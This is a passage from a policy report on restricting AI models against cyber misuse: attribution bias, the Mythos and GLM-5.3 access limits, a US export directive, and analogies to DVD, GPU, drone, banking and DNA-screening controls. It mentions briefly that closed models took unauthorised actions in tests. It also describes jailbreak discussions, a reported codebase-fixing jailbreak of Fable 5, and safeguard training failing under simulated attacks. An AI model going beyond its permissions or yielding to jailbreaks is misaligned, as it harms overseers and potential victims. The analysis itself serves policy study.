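The British and American warnings came after his second post, and they weaken his early observation that little had changed. The NCSC dates the rise to September, just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But news reports of both agencies' warnings name only attack frameworks and no model, and neither does CISA's list of five frameworks, as reported by The Hacker News. ARTEX had been available since July, and the FBI traced malicious use of it to at least August, so the framework could explain much of the rise without GLM-5.3. The agencies' evidence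 does not show how much GLM-5.3 contributed, if at all.

Lambert's claim that open models have not caused a catastrophe is better supported. If attacks had shut down power grids or hospitals across a country, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was involved. The agencies describe faster attacks on known weaknesses, which resembles the acceleration he expected. But the lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is much weaker evidence that criminals don't use it, because victims can rarely identify the model. That lack also does not refute Fasano and colleagues' claim that the model increased what malicious hackers could do.

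### Why the counts are not comparable

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 actions but could not tell whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. The answer became public because OpenAI disclosed what its own models had done, but a criminal with a private copy of a model would have no reason to make such a disclosure.

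| Case | Model | Who noticed or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with Claude, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic, the provider |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI models under test | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Not named | The ministry and Dream |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Not named | Microsoft |
| More than 200 organisations, October 2026 | Not named | CrowdStrike |

Both named models are closed, and in both cases the developer supplied the name. A simple count of confirmed cases would attribute all misuse to closed models, and Mishcon de Reya warns against reading Anthropic's data this way. Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers may deliberately avoid Anthropic by using open models or other providers, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

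The bias can also make displacement look like success. Suppose there are 2,000 attackers, half of them on hosted models and half on private copies. Providers detect 30% of the attackers on their services, while investigators identify the model in only 2% of the private cases. Providers then tighten their identity checks, and half of the hosted attackers move to private copies. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect:

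| | Attackers on hosted models | Attackers on private copies | Recorded hosted cases | Recorded private cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new checks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 20 |
| After the new checks | 500 | 1,500 | 150 | 30 |

Recorded cases fall by 44%, from 320 to 180, although the number of attackers stays the same. At the start, only half of the attackers use hosted models, but those models account for 94% of recorded cases. A provider could truthfully report that misuse of its service had halved.

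Burak Oktenli's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026) lists recent incidents in which closed models took unauthorised actions during tests, and argues that they call for better containment by developers, not federal review of every open-weight model. He is right that these incidents do not justify reviewing open models, but they are not evidence against review either, because equally serious misuse of a private copy might never reach the public record. He also wants governments to test high-risk systems with the tools and permissions they have in actual use, but criminals would not submit their systems for such tests, as a company could.

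There are a few signs of criminal interest in open models. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. People who boast on forums do not necessarily attack anyone, so these discussions cannot provide the missing count of misuse incidents.

Better evidence would have to come from attackers' own files and systems. Files like the archive that Dream obtained, or servers that police seize, might show which model an attacker's software was calling and whether that model ran on a private machine. The thousands of exposed ARTEX control panels might reveal the same details of their owners' settings. Even a modest sample would be more informative than the providers' totals, although it would miss attackers careful enough to hide their tools.

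## Cases in which access to models was restricted

Developers and the US government have restricted access to several powerful models since 2025. These cases provide some direct evidence of what restriction achieves, whereas incident records rarely show whether closed weights would have prevented an attack.

| Restriction | What it limited | How long | Who lost access | Closest alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
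| Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a closed model | 143 days until a comparable open-weight model | Everyone except about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Weaker public models |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Use of closed models by foreigners | 18 days | All customers, including Americans | GPT-5.5, older Claude models, GLM-5.2 |
| Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Weights | 14 days | Anyone who wanted a private copy | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
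| US export rule, January 2025 | Weights of the largest closed models | Four months, without enforcement | Almost nobody | Every published model |

Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so the restrictions on Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 governed who could use them as a hosted service. Z.ai's delay and the 2025 rule concerned the weights themselves.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

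Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it commercially (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). About 50 organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (Help Net Security) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. Anthropic said it limited access because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

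Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives some detail on the 10,000 serious flaws that the partners found. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's figures for open-source software are more informative. It scanned more than 1,000 projects, with these results for flaws that the model rated high or critical:

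| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

About 91% of the checked flaws were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Finding flaws had become easy, but checking, reporting and fixing them was slow. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

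Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. If maintainers made the 75 fixes in the 45 days after the April announcement and kept up that pace, they would have fixed about 240 of the 1,357 flaws (18%) by 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. This estimate is probably too low, because finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, so many fixes were still on the way, and Anthropic thinks it missed some that maintainers made quietly. For every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May, the 90 days ended by 20 August, just before the weights were published. The head start was therefore long enough for the first batch of flaws, but not for flaws found in July or for users who take months to install an update.

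In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Even 200,000 would be a thousand times as many as Glasswing reached, though a single fix in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai published one in less than three months.

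It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from keeping other people out. The partners would probably have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, but attackers could have searched for them at the same time. Attackers also had other tools for finding flaws. Anthropic says that generally available models can already find many of them, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the security firm Aisle claimed its own agents beat Mythos in several tests. Mythos Preview was more unusual for its ability to turn flaws into working attacks, so the restriction probably did most to delay the spread of that ability.

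### The directive of June 2026

By 12 June Anthropic had released another model, Fable 5, to the general public. Anthropic relied on filters and monitoring to prevent misuse, and required that customers' data be stored for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could use these runtime controls instead of limiting access to a short list of vetted users.

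The US government decided that this was not enough. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Khawam explains that the Commerce Department imposed it as a licence requirement for exporting the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable 5.

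The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had apparently learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers had also spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

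Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, and the government did not publish its evidence. But if Anthropic's account is right, the order denied attackers very little, because they could have immediately got the same help from a competitor.

The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and on Fable 5 on 30 June (Kahn, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, 2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the whole dispute lasted 18 days. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and to cooperate more closely with the government. The order may therefore have improved a runtime control, though it is unclear by how much.

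GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order. Sources disagree on whether that was 13 or 16 June, but CAISI dates the open-weight release to 16 June, so that is the better date for when people could run private copies. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost roughly half as much to run. It did not fully replace Mythos 5. Kahn points out that GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same flaws, but that nothing suggested it could combine them into a working attack. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, so most foreign attackers already lacked access to it.

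Restricting access hurt lawful users. Security teams had to wait for Mythos 5, and customers learned that a model they depended on could disappear overnight. Kahn reports that the order convinced potential customers, especially in Europe, that they needed a fallback, and that many more American companies were talking about open models. Such a shift would be the opposite of what supporters of restriction want, because it would move honest companies from a monitored service to private copies. Switching was harder than discussing it, though, because the strongest open models were Chinese, and a Western company that adopted one risked damage to its reputation and a later US ban.

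An essay in Lawfare argued that events in those weeks helped disprove the idea that the United States stays ahead by denying its best models to rivals. An 18-day restriction is weak evidence about competition that will last for years, but it shows that a badly targeted order can do a lot of harm immediately. The government kept the approach, and by October it was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, under a framework it had not published.

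### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick. According to the documentation, the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Attackers could download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 during the delay, but neither was nearly as good at building exploits.

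Besides testing the model and its safeguards, Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reported. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. According to Axios, Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 were of high or critical severity. That total covers the whole GLM family, so it does not show how many flaws the delay helped anyone find.

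*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and it failed in the simulated attacks by Fasano and colleagues. If the delay was meant to make private copies safe, it did not achieve that.

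Two weeks was also very short for a defensive head start. Anthropic reported that fixing one serious flaw took two weeks on average, so a partner who found a flaw on the first day might have had a fix by the last, with no time left for anyone to install it. Ninety days would have matched the software industry's normal schedule, but that is a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks.

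The delay may matter more as a precedent. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said it was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not have enforced such a requirement after 28 August.

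### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first US export rule for model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to many countries. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly twice the number used to train the largest models of the time.

The rule exempted all published weights, because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Officials reasoned that a foreign adversary would not bother to obtain a weaker model illegally when it could download a better one. The restriction would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time developers released a more powerful open model.

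In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the government told its officials not to enforce the rule, so the rule provides no evidence about whether controls on exporting weights work. An article in From the New World argued for undoing the rule but approved of its exemption for open models, because people in poorer countries can adapt them cheaply to local needs.

The rule could have made it harder to move an American company's most valuable weights abroad, but it could not have delayed GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which Chinese companies trained and published.

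### Licences that forbid military use

Meta banned military use of its open-weight model, Llama. Researchers in China, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, still adapted an early version of it with about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for tasks such as answering questions about military matters.

Meta had little power to stop a foreign army's research institute from using its model, since a lawsuit would have been close to hopeless. Özcan and colleagues conclude that technical access to the weights matters more for governance than legal limits on their use. That is true of armies and criminals, but a licence can still influence a company with lawyers, customers and assets in a country whose courts will enforce it.

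Many developers do not even use a licence to restrict how their models are used. The MIT licence, which is common for open models, has no rules about use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, while KIberblick reports that the licence is not MIT. Which licence applies would matter to a company deciding whether to build a product on the model, but hardly to someone planning a cyberattack.

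### The value of a delay

The restrictions affected attackers only where no similar model was available without restrictions. According to AISI, open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and Mythos Preview's 143-day lead falls within that range. The June order could achieve less because a competitor already sold the ability that apparently worried officials. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases have spread innovation around the world.

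A July article in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and advised governments to prepare for a world where anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argued that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about securing their own systems and those of companies. Critics of restriction can also point to displacement, which Gomes expects when restriction leaves users no supervised alternative.

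Supporters reply that open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, and that people may discover a dangerous ability only after the model is public. By contrast, a developer who withholds a harmless model for six months can still publish it later, though six months of research and business are lost. This difference is a strong argument for testing a model before release, but a weaker one for withholding it indefinitely, because another developer may publish something equivalent in the meantime.

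The two sides disagree less about Glasswing than their general positions suggest. The partners used their early access to secure software, as the Lawfare article recommends governments do, and they could do so before attackers had the same model. The June order instead took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks. Delaying attackers' access is most useful if defenders have the model throughout and have enough time to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

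The critics can show that the June order interrupted the work of many lawful customers, but nobody knows how many attackers moved to GLM-5.2 because of it or were already using it. The supporters can point to thousands of flaws that defenders found first, but they cannot show how many of those flaws attackers would have exploited if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### Whether a government could carry out a ban

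A ban on open-weight models would be a much stronger restriction than a delay. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend largely on whom the ban would apply to.

A government could forbid developers in its own country to publish weights. This is the most practical version, since these developers are few and easy to find. In the United States, it might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system regardless. An American ban would also not cover the Chinese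 companies that publish the strongest open models.

The government could instead forbid people to use or host foreign open models. Large companies would probably obey, and popular download sites could remove the files. But private copies and sites in other countries would remain, so criminals would lose little access. The Atlantic Council objects that such a ban would hurt the American start-ups, scientists and researchers who regularly use these models, and recommends that governments "regulate conduct, not code". Laws against conduct apply to someone who uses a private copy for a crime, but the police can usually enforce them only after the attack, and only if they can find the person.

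Concerns about sovereignty make other countries less likely to join a ban on open weights. A European company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could keep running a downloaded model whatever the US government decided. A ban would remove that protection and leave the company dependent on foreign providers, whose governments can order them to cut it off.

China's government could stop the release of new Chinese weights much more easily than America's could. In July Lawfare described emerging reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. Beijing had previously promoted AI as a public good for all humankind, and Chinese companies had used open releases to win acceptance abroad. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 the following month. If Beijing did impose controls, the gap between open and closed models might widen, and a delay by an American developer would then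 gain more time. People could still use every model Chinese companies had already published.

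## Evidence from enforcement in other fields

Even if governments stopped every new release, people would keep the models they had already downloaded and decide how to run them. Film studios, chipmakers and aviation regulators have faced the similar problem of controlling what people do with their own equipment for decades. Governments have also put controls on things people need to get from a provider, such as bank accounts, websites and synthetic DNA.

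| Case | Rule | Where enforcement happens |
|---|---|---|
| DVD copy protection | Only licensed players may decode a film, and US law bans tools that get around the lock | In the player, then in court |
| NVIDIA's mining limit | Certain graphics cards mine cryptocurrency at about half speed | In the card and its software |
| Drone identification and geofencing | Drones broadcast an identity, and some refused to enter restricted areas | In the drone, then with the police |
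| Age verification | Pornographic websites must check that visitors are adults | At the website |
| Money laundering | Banks must identify customers and report suspicious payments | At the bank |
| DNA screening | Companies check orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying | At the DNA company |

A sandbox on a private copy of a model resembles the controls on DVD players, graphics cards and drones, because the person it restrains owns the machine. Banks, websites and DNA companies, by contrast, can refuse to serve a customer, no matter what equipment the customer owns.

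### DVD copy protection

From 1996, film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS. Player manufacturers received the decryption keys only if they signed a licence with rules against copying. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around such locks and distributing tools that do so.

DVD encryption held for about three years, until October 1999, when the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous partners released a program that decrypted the discs. The studios sued *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted the program. A US court ordered the magazine to take it down in 2000 and an appeals court upheld the order a year later, but by then copies were on websites around the world. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

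The law was much more effective against companies. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after losing in court. RealNetworks gave up a similar product in 2010 and paid the film studios $4.5 million. Free copying programs remained easy to find, but no large company could sell a convenient one.

DVD sales kept growing for several years after the lock failed. The law's contribution to that growth is hard to judge, since many customers may never have wanted to copy a film.

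The comparison with AI is weakest on the type of harm. A studio loses money when millions of ordinary customers copy films, so a lock that stops most of them is worth having even if experts can open it. With a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the main worry is a few determined people, who might still carry out an attack even if a control stopped 99% of users.

### NVIDIA's limit on mining

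In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA responded with Lite Hash Rate, a limiter that roughly halved how fast certain cards could mine Ethereum. The company wanted to get more cards to gamers at better prices, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

NVIDIA's hash rate limit on the RTX 3060 is a useful precedent for attested AI chips that would slow unapproved programs. NVIDIA designed the limit, controlled the software and had strong reasons to make it work. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes the company's assurance that users could not remove the limit, because of "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware.

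TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that the limit first failed when NVIDIA accidentally released a driver without it. NVIDIA then introduced a stronger version, which the mining software company NiceHash defeated in stages.

| Date | What happened | Mining speed, compared with an unlimited card |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | NVIDIA launches the first limited card | About 50% |
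| March 2021 | NVIDIA's own driver removes the limit on that card | 100% |
| August 2021 | NiceHash partly defeats the stronger version | 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash fully unlocks nearly all limited cards | 100% |
| Later in May 2022 | NiceHash partly unlocks the last two models | 90% |

Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* describes the last step, which took only weeks even though those two cards had a revised limit. Most miners only had to install NiceHash's program and did not need to understand this work.

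NVIDIA could still issue new software, and The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series* reports that one later driver restored the limit. But miners could decline the update. NVIDIA eventually dropped the limit. *Latest NVIDIA Drivers Remove LHR Limiter From GPUs* suggests that the limit no longer served a purpose, because Ethereum had switched to a system that does not need mining.

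The limit did make the cards less attractive to miners for about a year, when the shortage was at its worst, though nobody has shown how many extra cards reached gamers. A delay of that length would also be valuable for AI, because open models were often about half a year behind closed ones in 2026.

Designers of AI chips might do better than NVIDIA did, because an expiring licence would eventually slow the chips of owners who refused updates. But harmful uses of AI would be harder to detect than Ethereum mining, which repeats one distinctive calculation. A language model does much the same arithmetic whether it is writing a poem or planning a break-in, so a chip could limit the amount of work but could hardly single out the harmful part.

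### Identification and geofencing for drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to have Remote ID, which it describes as a digital licence plate. The drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifying number, its own position, and the position of its operator or take-off point. Manufacturers had to comply from September 2022 and operators from September 2023, although the FAA was lenient with operators for another six months. The FAA had first wanted drones to report over the internet as well but dropped this as too difficult, so police need a receiver near the drone.

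They also need to find out whose number it is. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that local police could not look up owners themselves. They had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also worked on drug smuggling and other cases and typically replied within 48 hours. By the FAA's figures, the country had about 2.4 million drones at the end of 2022, or roughly 97,000 per agent. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this said the delay would be too long to help an investigation.

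The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. GAO interviewed only 23 law enforcement and drone groups and warns that they do not represent the whole country. But the lack of direct access was a fact about the system, so that finding does not depend on who was interviewed. The FAA was building a connection to its database and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app to use it, but neither had a timetable. Later that year, Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* reported that local police still could not get into the database.

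Agent credentials could have the same problem. A website that receives a valid credential may learn only a number or a web address, and if finding the person responsible takes two days, the agent will have finished long before then. Remote ID does help somewhat with people who don't comply. Justice Department officials told GAO that it might let the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose. But a missing registration is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since the FAA exempts very light drones flown for fun. A missing agent credential would be even weaker evidence while most legitimate agents have none.

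Geofencing is a stricter control because it prevents the flight. The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, began building it into its products in 2013. The drone compared its position with a map and would not fly in certain places, such as near major airports. By 2017 people could buy modifications that removed the restriction, but most owners presumably never looked for them.

In January 2025 DJI replaced the enforced zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It argued that the FAA had never required geofencing and that operators should be responsible for their own flights. It also pointed to Remote ID as a tool the authorities now had, although GAO had found seven months earlier that local police could barely use it. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the change would matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules.

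DJI's drone geofencing probably prevented many innocent mistakes, though there are no good figures. A sandbox guards against the same kind of mistake by an AI agent. Geofencing also shows that a control can disappear without anyone defeating it. No law required DJI to keep it, so a single commercial decision was enough to remove it.

A drone has to be near its target, where someone may notice it and call the police, while a private copy of a model can run unseen in a spare room for months.

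### Where users went after age-verification laws

Twenty-five US states passed laws between 2023 and 2026 requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors are at least 18, usually with an identity document. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked visitors from nearly all of these states instead of checking their ages. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, ignored the laws. Their parent company is in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether an American state could successfully sue it.

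Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users to study what people did after Pornhub shut down in their state. They compared these users with users in states where the site was still available. The panel's software recorded visits even when someone used a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's location. Their study is the best available measurement of displacement after an online restriction.

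| What happened to time on the 25 largest sites | Hours out of every 100 | Share of the time on sites that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 | Does not apply |
| Continued on complying sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 | 59% |
| Moved from complying sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 21% |
| Stopped | 10 | 21% |

The results fit neatly into the displacement model. About 51% of the activity met the control (s), which blocked 41% of what it met (d). Half of the blocked time moved to other sites (r), and an hour there counts the same as an hour on Pornhub (q = 1). The overall reduction is then:

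0.51 × 0.41 × (1 − 0.5 × 1) ≈ 10%

Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, while time spent on all adult sites fell by 8%, so data from Pornhub alone would have made the laws look far more effective than they were. An AI company that counts misuse only on its own service could make the same error.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how the laws affected different groups. Adults under 25 gave up a smaller share of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. Households with children cut back more than households without. No group reduced its total viewing time by more than 15%. The panel included no devices belonging to minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, so the study could not measure how well the laws worked for them.

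Brown and colleagues had data on visits to more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful movement towards them. Nearly all the users who switched went to XVideos and XNXX, which were large, familiar and still open. Critics of restrictions often expect the opposite, as Gomes does for AI, predicting that people will be pushed towards obscure and more dangerous suppliers.

Studies of internet searches point in the same direction. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg et al., 2025) found that three months after age-verification laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51% and searches for a site that ignored the law had risen by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs also rose. An analysis by George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center think tank, found that VPN searches jumped by 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about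 20 weeks. These percentages suggest that people started looking for alternatives almost immediately, but they do not show how many people switched, because a search is not a visit and the sites started from different levels.

If all 25 sites had blocked visitors, and 59% of the time had continued through VPNs as it did on the sites that complied, total time would have fallen by about 41% instead of 10%. The actual drop would probably have been smaller, since people with no open site left would have had more reason to get a VPN.

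These numbers do not transfer directly to AI. The panel consisted of adults looking for lawful material, who faced almost no risk of punishment and could get around the block easily. A criminal banned by an AI provider has a stronger motive to continue, but running a private copy of a large model takes far more money and effort than using a VPN. The share of banned users who move to private copies could therefore be higher or lower than the share of Pornhub's visitors who carried on.

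The panel also did not record private browsing, and 87% of its devices were desktop computers, although most people visit these sites on phones. Brown and colleagues followed users for only about two months after each shutdown.

### Customer checks at banks

Banks in almost every country must identify their customers, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones. American financial institutions filed more than four million such reports in 2023. Proposals to check cloud companies' customers are modeled on this system, and Ansari includes financial monitoring among three existing regimes from which AI governance could learn.

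The measured results of anti-money-laundering enforcement are poor. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion through the financial system in 2009, and that the authorities had seized or frozen perhaps 0.2% of it, or around $3 billion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that between 2010 and 2014 member states froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscated 1.1%. In a 2020 paper, Ronald Pol estimated that the rules had an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that compliance cost over a hundred times the sum recovered.

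All of these estimates depend on a guess about the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can observe. They also leave out deterrence. The rules lead criminals to pay launderers a commission, keep cash they would prefer to bank, and perhaps avoid some crimes because the profits would be hard to spend. Bank records can also help convict someone years later, even if investigators recover no money. The share of funds intercepted therefore understates the rules' effect, but even a generous correction would leave most criminal money untouched.

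Rules against money laundering are close to universal, yet laundering continues, which casts some doubt on the idea that controls on services work when everyone must comply. This is partly because some banks comply only on paper. Between 2007 and 2015, the small Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank handled about €200 billion for foreign customers, much of it suspicious. Criminals can also use cash, property or trade in goods instead of bank transfers.

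A more basic difficulty is that illicit payments look like legitimate ones. A bank sees a payment of $8,000 to a building company and has to guess whether the payment was for real work. Providers of AI models are in a somewhat better position because they can read the request, but they often have to guess its purpose. Like banks, they also get large numbers of false alerts.

### The DNA test that most companies failed

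Biologists can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* divides the company's screening into comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checking whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Because the company decides whether to ship the order, it is well placed to stop a malicious customer.

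Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA largely on their own initiative. They took the first steps after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen their orders voluntarily, and the group estimates that they have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. In principle, then, a fairly small number of suppliers provides wide coverage.

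In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested DNA synthesis screening by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes the test, which Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate the FBI had approved. The researchers ordered under a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and had the fragments sent to the office of an organisation without a laboratory.

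Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped fragments. Only one of them asked for evidence that an outside body had authorised the work, and it asked about a toxin in the order, not about the influenza virus. After law enforcement contacts indicated that they would speak to the companies, the researchers placed new orders with eight American firms outside the consortium, and all eight shipped again.

The researchers had made the first orders somewhat hard to recognise, though a company following the official guidance could have detected them. The researchers could not tell how many companies missed the sequences and how many noticed but shipped anyway. Several members of the consortium later said they had noticed. They shipped because each fragment was harmless by itself and legal to sell, and because a customer who had to wait for extra checks would go to a competitor.

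The test therefore measured the effect of voluntary rules more than the quality of the screening technology. The 36 companies did not hand over a working virus, since producing an infectious virus from DNA takes considerable further skill. Edison and colleagues also think the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because people have some immunity from related strains.

Some evidence suggests the weakness continued. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the Institute for Progress, reports that a company sent a fragment of the Ebola virus's genome to the authors' shared office in 2025 without asking any questions.

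France provides the most encouraging result. The French government's rules on certain DNA fragments became widely known among suppliers in 2024. Edison and colleagues report that adoption of screening tools then rose specifically among companies serving French researchers, including firms that had earlier turned down free tools. They give no figures, and France's rule would not have covered the fragments in their own test. Still, these companies changed their behavior once they faced criminal liability, which suggests that the main obstacle had been commercial.

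### The law on DNA screening in 2026

Before November 2026 the United States relied mostly on guidance. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains that companies had no enforceable duty to follow it, although they already could not legally sell certain regulated sequences to unauthorised people. In a 2024 framework, the government told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened, which put some commercial pressure on companies that didn't.

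On 5 November the White House issued a stricter policy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers with simulated malicious orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

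That would close much of the gap between what companies promise and what they do, but private companies and individuals without federal money can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also withdraw the policy.

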